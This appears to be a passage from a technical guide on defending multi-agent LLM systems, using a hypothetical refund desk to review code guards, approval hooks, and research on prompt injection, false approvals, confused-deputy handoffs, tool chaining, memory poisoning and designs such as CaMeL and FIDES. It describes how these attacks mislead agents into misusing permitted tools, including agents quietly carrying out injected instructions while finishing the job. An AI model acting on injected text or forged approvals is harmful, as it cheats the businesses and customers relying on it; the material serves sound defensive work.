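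The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of questions in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and people can ask in many ways. Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker but more precise rule that would block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but customers who phrased their request differently would have to try again. A form with a "request a refund" button would be less awkward at the refund desk.

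Researchers have designed languages for such rules. According to Hong and colleagues, AgentSpec uses temporal logic to restrict the order of tool calls, while Progent has a language for policies on an agent's privileges. A refund desk could use AgentSpec for "pay only after approval", which is a rule about order, and Progent for "the Reader may never pay", which is a rule about privileges.

It may need neither. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments, asking the user for confirmation through fixed code, or replying with a prepared text. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or a record of where data came from. The refund rule above fits in an ordinary Python function. A special language becomes more useful when a company has many rules to keep consistent or wants non-programmers to review them.

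### What the guards changed

Hong and colleagues also wrote guards by hand and ran agents with and without them. The system prompt contained the full policy in both conditions. The table shows how often the unguarded agents broke at least one enforceable requirement and how many tasks the agents completed on the first try.

| Test set and model | Unguarded runs with a violation | Tasks completed, without → with guards |
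|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36 → 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68 → 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59 → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59 → 67% |
| Medical records with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured |

With guards, the violation rate was zero in every row, but as with Agent-C, the guards enforced the same rules that defined a violation. Without guards, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o, and today's models may do better still. But hostile users got the unguarded GPT-5 to break a rule in most runs, and a shop that pays real refunds should plan for such users.

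Completion didn't fall in any of the tests. The gains for the car assistant and the medical records were unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on the 50 airline tasks were small enough to be chance, and the difference for GPT-5 was a single task.

Hong and colleagues suggest that agents completed more tasks because each blocked call came with an explanation of the rule it broke. CrewAI's standard message for a blocked call gives only the tool's name, so CrewAI users may not get the same benefit. A developer can provide the explanation by running the check inside the tool and returning, for instance, "the customer paid 80 euros, so the refund cannot exceed 80".

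In the medical tests, an agent without guards broke a rule in 39 per cent of ordinary runs when it had two general tools for sending web requests, and in 23 per cent when it had eight narrower tools. With the narrower tools, it also completed slightly fewer tasks (59 instead of 64 per cent).

Some guards needed information that the original tools didn't take as input. In the airline tests, the tool for canceling a ticket had an extra argument for the customer's identity, which the agent's model filled in and the guard compared with the ticket's owner. This check catches accidental mix-ups, but a misled model could enter the owner's identity when the customer is someone else. At the refund desk, the ticket number that the program stored at the start of the run is a better source.

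### Guards that rely on a model's judgment

A language model can judge requirements that are hard to write as code, such as whether a refund is a reasonable response to a complaint. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model guards on 580 scenarios from areas such as customer service, email and finance.

Three guards examine each tool call before it runs. One checks the arguments, another looks for required steps the agent has skipped, and the last looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. The paper describes the guards as rule-based, but all three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the call. If a guard flags a call, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its plan up to twice. After that, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

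Without guards, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. Adding guards turned 30 of the failures into successes and wrongly blocked only 2 of the scenarios the agent had passed, but it left 121 failures (80 per cent) uncorrected.

The guards still did better than safety instructions added to the system prompt, and raised the overall score of all six models tested by between 2.8 and 7.7 percentage points. The instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, but they changed the scores of the three strongest models by less than half a point, and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's.

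These results aren't directly comparable with those of Hong and colleagues, who counted only violations of rules that their code could check, because Naik and colleagues counted every kind of failure, including wrong answers and unnecessary calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped create the scenarios, ran the guards and graded the results, so the grading may have favored the guards. The grader agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

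The benchmark also provides limited evidence about attacks. Just under a third of the scenarios contain a deliberate complication, such as prompt injection, missing data or an error message, and the overall figures don't separate prompt injection from the rest. A hostile ticket might also influence the guard, because the guard's model receives the conversation containing the ticket's text.

Model-judged guards have one advantage over ToolGuard in that they check for steps the agent has left out. Missing tool calls were the most common failure in the benchmark. If the Payer tried to pay without an order lookup, a model might detect the omission even without a written rule. For the refund desk, code should enforce the amount, the buyer and the approval, since the shop has exact data for all three. A model could flag odd requests among the refunds that pass, such as a complaint about a lamp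 on an order for shoes.

### Approval before a call and review after a task

A person can also decide whether a tool call runs. CrewAI's guide includes a sample hook that pauses before an agent sends an email, buys something or deletes a file. The hook shows the tool's name and arguments in a terminal on the computer running the crew, and blocks the call unless the operator types "yes".

The sample is convenient for a developer working at that computer but would be risky on a server. Python's standard function for reading typed input raises an error when no input is available. If that error reached the hook, CrewAI would discard the error and send the email without approval. A developer who adapts the sample should put the question inside a `try` block like the one above.

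The refund desk would do better with a hook that checks the staff approval system for a stored decision and blocks the payment if there is none. That way, nobody has to be at a terminal when the tool call arrives. The decision should cover both the order and the amount, so that approval for 75 euros can't be used to release 750 euros.

Approval also works better when staff can see the relevant order details. An employee who sees only "refund 800 euros, order 1052" has no reason to object, so the approval page should show the price and earlier refunds from the order database next to the amount the agent requested. Better still, the argument rule can run first, so that staff never receive a request for more than the customer paid. Any hook that changes arguments should also run before the approval check. Otherwise, staff could approve one amount and the tool could pay another.

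Review after a task can't stop a tool call because the tools have already run. An employee who reads the Payer's report can find a wrong refund and try to recover the money, but can't prevent the payment. Zwerdling and colleagues note that automatic checks after an action are easier to build but often come too late. The output guardrails described earlier have the same limit.

Later review suits work that has no effect until someone uses it, such as a draft reply. It can also reveal patterns that don't show in a single call, such as ten small refunds to one bank account in a week. The refund desk could require approval before every refund over 100 euros and have an employee review a daily list of the smaller ones. If staff had to approve every five-euro refund in advance, they would probably start approving them without reading.

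## How manipulated task text gets past roles and rules

Manipulated text can mislead a model into using a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. It can also feed a false statement to a check that takes its facts from text. If either method works, a dishonest customer can cheat the refund desk, even though the text can't add a tool to an agent's tool list or change a rule written in code.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

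A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. The one in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suits the refund desk. The attacker can write requests, influence documents that an agent retrieves, supply files, plant entries in an agent's memory, and control or impersonate an untrusted agent. The attacker has no stolen credentials, administrator rights or prior access to the computer that runs the agents.

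At the refund desk, the attacker could be any customer. Customers can write as many tickets as they like and attach files to them, but they can't log in to the staff approval system, edit the crew's configuration or call the payment service directly. They can therefore influence the crew only through text that an agent reads.

### Where outside text enters a task prompt

Outside text can enter a task prompt before the run starts through a template placeholder, for example if the shop inserts a ticket's subject line into a task description. Tool results add more during the run. `read_ticket` is the obvious source, but `lookup_order` can be one too, because an order record may contain a delivery note the customer typed.

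Text also arrives through the outputs of earlier tasks and through memory, which consists of notes that the framework saves and inserts into later prompts. Both are harder to screen because a model has usually rewritten the customer's words. A filter that looks for suspicious customer messages may not flag the Checker's write-up. A note in memory may also come from a ticket that the desk closed weeks ago.

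To find out which agents are exposed to a customer's text, a developer has to trace where that text goes as well as which tools each agent can use.

### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

In November 2026, Lazer and colleagues published their study of the open-source agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. They kept the attackers' goals, the inputs and the tools as similar as each framework allowed. They counted an attack as successful only if it had its forbidden effect, such as opening a protected file, and not if the model merely proposed the action.

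The table shows the results of all twelve experiments. The percentages are the share of answers that repeated a planted falsehood.

| Experiment | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the user's request | Forbidden tool used | Forbidden tool used | Resisted | Forbidden tool used |
| Injection in a document | Forbidden tool used | Forbidden tool used | Resisted | Forbidden tool used |
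| Chain of permitted tools | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Shell command | Stopped by approval step | Resisted | Resisted | Resisted |
| Decoded text passed to a privileged agent | Partly succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Command passed from planner to executor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| File link changed after the check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
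| File path outside the permitted folder | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| False claims in the conversation | 78.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 66.9% |
| False records in long-term memory | 47.6% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| Unauthorized delegation, without → with a check | Succeeded → blocked | Succeeded → blocked | Succeeded → blocked | Succeeded → blocked |
| False approval, without → with a check | Succeeded → blocked | Succeeded → blocked | Succeeded → blocked | Succeeded → blocked |

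All four frameworks ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model that is easier to mislead than most. Except in the memory tests, the study reports a verdict for each framework rather than a success rate, so an attack marked "resisted" might still work one time in ten. The researchers also added many of the checks themselves, so the table compares particular configurations and can't rank the frameworks.

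The study didn't test CrewAI or Langflow, so results that depend on the model's judgment may not carry over to them. Results that depend on a missing check probably will, since CrewAI also passes one agent's output to the next and runs a delegated task with the receiving agent's tools.

### Forbidden actions that seem necessary

In the two injection experiments, the agent had to summarize a project report. It also had a tool for reading a secret file, which it didn't need for the summary. Its instructions were not to use sensitive tools unnecessarily or disclose confidential files. The researchers tried four styles of injection, first in the user's request and then in a retrieved document.

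Manipulated text failed in every framework when it told the model to drop its instructions, imitated the start of a new task, or claimed special authority. A fourth style presented the secret file as something the agent had to inspect to do the summary properly. This led the agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw to call the forbidden tool, although none of them put the secret in its final answer. The AutoGen agent did not call the tool or include the secret in its final answer.

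The wording of the instructions may explain this pattern. They banned disclosure absolutely, and that ban held, but they banned only unnecessary use of the tool. A model that accepted the attacker's account of the task could therefore call the tool and still appear to follow the rule. The call does harm even without disclosure, because it puts the secret in the text the agent works from, and a later tool call could send it elsewhere.

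This kind of attack gets past advisory constraints, and it gets past an agent-wide tool list if the tool it uses is on the list. Giving each task its own tool list stops the attack, as when the Payer's work is split into payment and notification.

Explicit warnings about injected instructions make attacks less likely to succeed, but some still do. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) added such warnings to the prompts of five models in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. On a set of tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked, the attack success rate fell from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent.

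Such an attack can be hard to notice. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 often carried out injected instructions alongside the user's request, as if the task required them. It completed the requested work in 94.3 per cent of the runs under attack, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would usually have found nothing wrong.

### Output that becomes an instruction

Lazer and colleagues tested the confused deputy problem with a project summary that contained a request to read a protected file. One agent processed the summary and passed the request to a second agent, which could read files.

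Without a check on the handoff, the second agent read the file and put the secret in its report in all four frameworks. In the protected version, an authorization step checked whether the first agent had the right to delegate that action. The first agent lacked that right, so the system removed the action and the file path from the handoff. The second agent also lost its file tool or was replaced by an agent without one. None of the frameworks then disclosed the secret.

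The handoff in this experiment was a structured record with separate fields for the action, the file, the reason and the claimed authority. The attacker's instruction fit into those fields, so structure alone didn't help. A CrewAI developer who replaces the Reader's free-text summary with typed fields should therefore choose fields that hold data, such as an order number and a complaint category. A field called "recommended action" would pass a customer's demand to the next agent.

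Another experiment used an agent that could decode text but had no access to files. The system automatically passed the decoded text to an agent that could create them. In three frameworks, the second agent followed the decoded instruction and created the file. In LangChain, it also called the file-creation tool, but a decoding error garbled the file's name. The decoding agent had no dangerous tools, so a reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately would have judged it harmless.

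Before a privileged agent acts on a request, code should check where the request came from and whether its source was allowed to make it. Both cases lack this check. At the refund desk, the grant for order 1043 served this purpose.

### Safeguards where the action happens

Some attacks misled the agents but still failed because a safeguard stopped the action before it took effect. In the shell experiment, hostile text asked for commands that would list and then delete a folder. LangChain's agent tried to follow the instructions, but an approval step paused it before any command ran. The agents in the other three frameworks ignored the instructions, so their safeguards weren't needed.

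Another experiment separated a planner, which could only read maintenance requests, from an executor that could run shell commands. When a request explicitly asked for an outside connection that would give a stranger control of the computer, every framework produced a matching command. The command reached the executor, but a filter that recognized this type of connection blocked it. A vaguer request produced an ordinary remote-login command, which the filter let through to a simulated shell. The filter blocked only the pattern it was built to detect, so other commands could still pass from the planner to the executor.

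The two file experiments show that the timing of a check matters too. All four frameworks kept the agent inside its permitted folder when a path pointed outside it. But all four opened the protected file when the attacker changed a file link between the check and the read. The refund desk has a similar gap if it checks an approval at the start of a task and pays several minutes later, because staff may have withdrawn the approval in between. The payment tool should check the approval again as it pays.

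### False claims of approval or identity

An attacker can get past an approval rule if the agent accepts false evidence of approval. Lazer and colleagues sent an executor agent a message from an untrusted source, which claimed that a trusted reviewer had approved the creation of a file. In the unprotected version, the executor accepted the text as approval and created the file in all four frameworks.

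In the protected version, a separate reviewer examined each request and recorded what it had approved, including the action, file name and request number. A coordinator compared this record with the request before anything ran. The false approval failed everywhere, and genuine requests from the reviewer still worked.

A false approval succeeded in every framework, although claims of special authority had failed in all of them in the injection experiments. The application's design explains the difference. Nothing in the agent's task in the injection tests called for an authority to intervene, and the model ignored the claim. Written approval was the normal way to get something done in the approval test, so the attacker only had to supply one.

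A false approval gets past any sequence rule that takes its "approved" state from text, even if code enforces the order perfectly. As already described, the remedy is to look up the decision in the staff approval system and take the sender's identity from the program's own records.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

In the tool-chaining experiment, an agent had tools for reading, encoding and writing files, and its task was to summarize a deployment report. Hostile text contained instructions to read a secret, encode it and write the result into another report. The agent read the secret in every framework.

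What happened next varied by framework. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the agent had read the file, so the result is strong evidence that agents read files without authorization but weaker evidence that they complete the whole attack chain. Getting the secret out requires the whole chain, but defenders can't rely on the agent stopping partway.

At the refund desk, such a chain can run across several agents. Suppose a ticket leads the Checker to look up another customer's order and include that customer's home address in its write-up. The Payer then copies the address into an email to the ticket's author. The Checker is allowed to use `lookup_order`, the Payer is allowed to use `send_email`, both calls have valid arguments, and the tasks run in the correct sequence.

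A shared session record like OpenAgentFlow's could catch this. The shop could also prevent it by changing the tools. `lookup_order` could refuse any order that doesn't belong to the ticket's author, and `send_email` could fill in a fixed template from the database. For a desk with five tools, changing the tools is probably less work than tracking every piece of data.

### False information in memory

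Memory poisoning means planting false information that an agent later treats as knowledge. Unlike the other attacks, it doesn't require any forbidden action at the time the information is planted. For example, a customer might get a note into the refund desk's memory saying that staff have agreed to waive approval for that customer's orders. Weeks later, a legitimate run retrieves the note and the Payer relies on it.

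Lazer and colleagues first planted false claims in the conversation, across 12 subject areas. The agents repeated the claims in 66.9 to 92.8 per cent of answers, and never produced them in a control without the planted text. The claims persisted over three consecutive questions at rates ranging from about 60 per cent in OpenClaw to 96 per cent in LangGraph.

Having the model check its answers did not protect against the falsehood. LangGraph's setup drafted an answer and then verified it, and AutoGen's had one agent respond and another criticize, yet both repeated the falsehood more often than LangChain's, which answered directly. The verifying step apparently drew on the same poisoned conversation. OpenClaw repeated the falsehood least often, but it also gave the fewest correct answers to clean questions (61.3 per cent, compared with 87.5 or more for the others).

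To test long-term memory, the researchers stored 84 clean and 72 false records and asked each framework 228 questions in each of three rounds. The search retrieved false records for 82.3 per cent of the poisoned questions. This rate was the same in all four frameworks because they used the same index. The agents repeated the falsehood in 45 to 49 per cent of cases, so retrieving a false record didn't always lead to a false answer.

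These long-term figures are a poor guide to how often a real system would fail. Almost half of the stored records were false, a far larger share than a single customer could plant in a busy shop's memory. The agents also answered only 24 to 33 per cent of clean questions correctly, as scored by the study's automatic check for similar meaning. The conversation results are more reliable because the control and the clean questions came out as expected.

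Tool lists and sequence rules don't address memory poisoning, because the agent later acts on false information while still using permitted tools in the permitted order. It helps if the memory store records where each note came from, because the framework can then label a customer's statement as such or leave it out. For refunds, the simplest rule is that the agent may use memory to choose a tone or recall an earlier complaint, but never to establish the facts behind a payment.

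### The OWASP list

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list's ten categories, ASI01 to ASI10, and illustrates most of them with real incidents. The list is organized by what goes wrong, but a developer fixing a problem needs to know which check was missing. The table matches the categories to the missing checks.

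| Bypass | Missing check | OWASP categories |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action seems necessary | Does this task need this tool? | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, ASI02 Tool Misuse |
| Output becomes an instruction | Was the source entitled to request this? | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse, ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution, ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| False approval or identity | Does a trusted record confirm the claim? | ASI07, ASI10 Rogue Agents |
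| Permitted steps add up to harm | Is this step acceptable after the earlier ones? | ASI02 |
| False information in memory | Who wrote this, and has anyone confirmed it? | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |

Most of these codes follow Lazer and colleagues, who assigned one or two to each experiment. ASI03 is an addition. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as covering agents that reuse or escalate inherited access, as a restricted agent does when it uses another agent's tools. The ASI10 label fits less well, because OWASP describes rogue agents as misaligned or deceptive, and the agent in the approval test had accepted a false claim as true.

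Two more categories apply to the refund desk. ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers a false signal that spreads through a pipeline, as the Reader's misleading summary could. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers cases where an employee approves a refund because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. The remaining category, ASI04, covers compromised tools and other components, which an attacker can exploit without misleading a model.

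### Tests that include CrewAI

In the most direct comparison involving CrewAI, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Nguyen and Husain built the same university information service in CrewAI and in AutoGen, with an orchestrator that passes requests to specialists in areas such as finance and course registration. They ran 13 attack scenarios once with each of five models, for 65 cases per framework. The CrewAI agents rejected 20 attacks (30.8 per cent) and the AutoGen agents rejected 34 (52.3 per cent).

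Not all of the other 45 CrewAI cases were breaches. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry it out, even if an outside safeguard then stopped it. One of the 13 scenarios was an ordinary request for a student's record, which served as a baseline. Seven others asked the agents to reveal the other agents they worked with, their instructions or their tools, and these account for 9 of the 14 extra successes on CrewAI. Disclosing such details doesn't transfer any money, though it would help someone write a better ticket.

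Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to the way the frameworks pass on work. In AutoGen, the next agent receives the whole conversation and can recognize an attack in it. CrewAI's orchestrator rewrites the request as a new task, which may remove the warning signs. This explanation is plausible and matches the 2024 recording in which a CrewAI agent received a manager's question without the original task. But they didn't test it separately, and they used only CrewAI's hierarchical arrangement. A sequential crew, where the developer assigns the tasks, might do better or worse.

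Other evidence suggests that the choice of framework matters less than this. Nguyen and Husain describe an earlier test in which Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran identical agents in both frameworks. Unit 42 traced most weaknesses to loosely written prompts, missing input checks and overly broad tool access, all of which a developer can introduce in either framework.

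*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) scored attacks on CrewAI, AutoGen and MetaGPT more strictly. The researchers changed the agent that runs code so that it wrote a harmless marker to a file instead of running the attacker's program, and they counted an attack only if the marker appeared. This measure is more useful to a shop because it distinguishes an agent that talks about a forbidden action from one that performs it.

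Tests with newer models suggest that the choice of model can affect attack success more than the choice of framework. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on agents doing legal work succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 58.1 per cent of cases in OpenAI's own agent framework and 59.1 per cent in OpenClaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 9.5 per cent in Anthropic's framework and 12.5 per cent in OpenClaw.

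In INFUSE, however, the surrounding program made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple test program and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 22.4 per cent worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too, but a drop this large suggests that attack success rates in one framework are a poor guide to those in another. Developers who use CrewAI or Langflow therefore need to test their own crew or flow.

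### How far stronger models reduce the problem

Newer models resist many attacks that worked on GPT-4o-mini, though progress has been uneven. In INFUSE, which tested 19 models, attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 33.8 per cent of runs, the second-highest rate. GPT-5 did only somewhat better, with a rate of 26.3 per cent, while the rate for GPT-5.4 was 12.6 per cent. A language model judged each run to produce these figures. An automatic check for concrete traces of an attack gave a rate of 19.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

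In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general ability only weakly predicted its resistance to attack. They analyzed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. The contestants had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the conversation and knew which tool call they were aiming for.

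The best recent figures on fixed sets of attacks are much lower. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark drawn from such competitions. An attacker with one try succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases. With 15 tries, the attacker succeeded in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 24 to 53 per cent for most models from other companies.

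Attackers who adapt succeed far more often. For the same system card, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. Against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios and in 57 per cent of all tries. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions cut the success rate to 13 per cent of tries, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker stronger than a realistic one because it was trained on the same scenarios it was tested on.

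All of those successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system diverts requests to it when a classifier flags them as possible hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier requests, and the fallback model is still part of the product customers use. Claude Opus 5 also did well on the fixed benchmark, but attacks on it succeeded in all 40 scenarios and in 91 per cent of attempts.

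OpenAI's results follow a similar pattern. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks but on 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. OpenAI also tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's environment. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers, so the low success rates seen with human attackers may rise once attackers use such tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure.

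Small failure rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each hostile ticket has a 3.77 per cent chance of misleading the agent, a customer who sends 20 has a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1 per cent per ticket, the chance is 2 per cent for 20 tickets and about 10 per cent for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks never work on a given model and people learn from their failures. Even so, a shop that accepts unlimited tickets can't treat a low rate as zero, and a limit on tickets per customer would help.

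Better resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee better resistance to another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify when users made harmful requests. The claims in those tests came from users rather than from text hidden in documents, but the weakness is similar to the one that false approvals exploited in all four frameworks.

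A better model can't replace the missing checks, though it is still worth having because it will mislead staff less often and handle odd tickets that no rule covers. In the November 2026 study, gpt-4o-mini leaked the secret in every framework when nobody checked the delegation, and in none when the system checked it. For the refund desk, adding that check is likely to cost less than moving every agent to the most expensive model, and its effect doesn't depend on which model the shop uses.

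## Keeping untrusted text out of decisions about what to do next

The checks described so far examine an action after a model has chosen it. Other designs fix the set of allowed actions before any model reads outside material, so a malicious ticket cannot add an action.

### Writing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model called the planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and an executor carries them out. The executor can be a smaller model, an agent, or ordinary code that matches each step to a function. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Before the assistant opens the calendar, the planner writes one step to read today's entries and another to email them to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar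 entry can change the body of that email, but it can't add a second email.

A verifier, as Del Rosario and colleagues call it, can inspect the plan before anything runs. It may be a person, a set of rules or another model. If it is a model, they recommend giving it a different prompt from the planner's, or using a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. For high-stakes work, they want an expert to approve the whole plan. Someone who approves one step at a time may never notice that a plan that looks sound rests on a wrong assumption.

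The pattern assumes that the request is trustworthy. If the planner at the refund desk read the customer's ticket, it would be planning from the attacker's text, so it should receive only the shop's own instruction, such as "process ticket 5512". The steps hardly ever change, so the developer can write the plan once, as the task list of a sequential crew, instead of having a model generate it.

### A manager that plans again

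Del Rosario and colleagues map the pattern onto CrewAI's hierarchical process, with the manager as planner and the workers as executors. The match is loose because the manager reads each worker's answer before choosing what to delegate next, so each answer from the Reader gives ticket text a chance to influence that choice. The pattern's full protection would require the manager to write every assignment before the Reader opens the ticket, and code to block any departure from that list.

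Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that a fixed plan can fail without any attacker, for example because an interface is outdated or a software package is missing. They argue that general-purpose agents therefore have to replan, and that a new plan often needs new permissions too. Security then depends on what the planner reads when it replans. They criticize Progent because it feeds unrestricted tool results to a model that then updates the agent's policy. If a model has to judge a proposed change, they would give that model a narrow, structured record instead.

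At the refund desk, the order lookup might fail because the database is down. Code could report the failure to the planner using one of a few fixed error codes, and the planner could retry or pass the ticket to a person. If the planner also received the Reader's notes, text from the ticket could influence it to skip the lookup.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

Security researchers distinguish control flow (which calls run and in what order) from data flow (the values inside those calls). A fixed plan protects only the control flow. An attacker who writes a ticket can't add a payment to the refund desk's plan, but can supply a false order number or amount for the payment already in it.

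Planned steps can also do more than they seem to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan contains only a search and a move command. A hostile file could still lead it to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

### A reading model without tools

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern as a remedy. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable. The privileged model can refer to that variable by name without receiving its contents, and ordinary code inserts the value when a tool runs.

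When the planner needs to learn something from the text to continue, the quarantined model can return a typed answer, such as yes or no. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer may be false, but it carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and free text has no such limit.

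Suppose a customer has four orders. Code looks them up from the customer's account, and the Reader returns one of those orders, one of four complaint categories, and whether the customer wants a refund. That is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits, or 32 possible answers, and the shop can check in advance that none of them leads to a payment it wouldn't accept. A field for any four-digit order number would allow 10,000 values, most of them other people's orders. The Reader has no field for the amount, because code takes it from the order database.

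### Labels that follow the data

Some untrusted values have to stay in use as free text, such as a summary that goes into an email. Labels can restrict where such values may go. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each value an integrity label (trusted, T, or untrusted, U) and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When code or a model combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

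T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ⊔ {Ben, Cleo, Dov} = {Ben, Cleo}

Before a tool runs, code checks the labels. One policy allows a consequential action only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The second policy would stop the refund desk from emailing one customer's home address to another customer, even though each tool call is permitted.

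Labels also apply to the planner's conversation. Once it contains untrusted text, everything the planner writes afterwards counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured how this affects task completion on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks across four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no attack, policy checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate from 93.3 to 20 per cent on the Slack tasks and from 75 to 37 per cent on the office tasks. With the same checks, FIDES, which keeps untrusted results in variables outside the planner's conversation, completed 47.6 per cent of the Slack tasks and 59 per cent of the office tasks.

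The variables alone didn't stop every injection. Without policy checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. With the checks on, the researchers found no real successes against either agent.

Strict integrity labels would block every payment at the refund desk, because the order number comes from the untrusted ticket. The shop would need a rule for upgrading the label to trusted, for example after code confirms that the ticket's author placed the order. The protection would then be no more reliable than that check.

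### CaMeL

CaMeL combines a plan written in advance, a quarantined reader and labels. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the refund desk, it might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(ticket_id)
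order_id = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", ticket)
order = lookup_order(order_id)
approved = order.price <= 100 or request_approval(order_id)
if approved:
    issue_refund(order_id)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. At the second line it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer. Text in the ticket can change the value of `order_id` but can't add a line to the program. The interpreter also records each value's sources and permitted readers, and values computed from `order_id` inherit its record. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

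According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tests on AgentDojo found CaMeL far more secure than defenses that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result from a newer run without attacks, in which CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 harmless plans, and in 22 other tasks the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so it isn't clear how many of those 22 failures CaMeL caused. They expect a stronger planner to reduce such failures.

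*Can CaMeLs Talk?* does have such a baseline, for 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Adding CaMeL to every agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became apparent only after a tool returned its result, and the program had no branch for that step.

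*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can also miss a dependence on untrusted text. For example, a program might set `fraud = False` and change it to `True` only if the ticket contains a certain claim. When the claim is absent, the second assignment never runs, so `fraud` keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the ticket. CaMeL also lacks a mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its creators have called such a proof an important next step.

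### Why protecting each agent isn't enough

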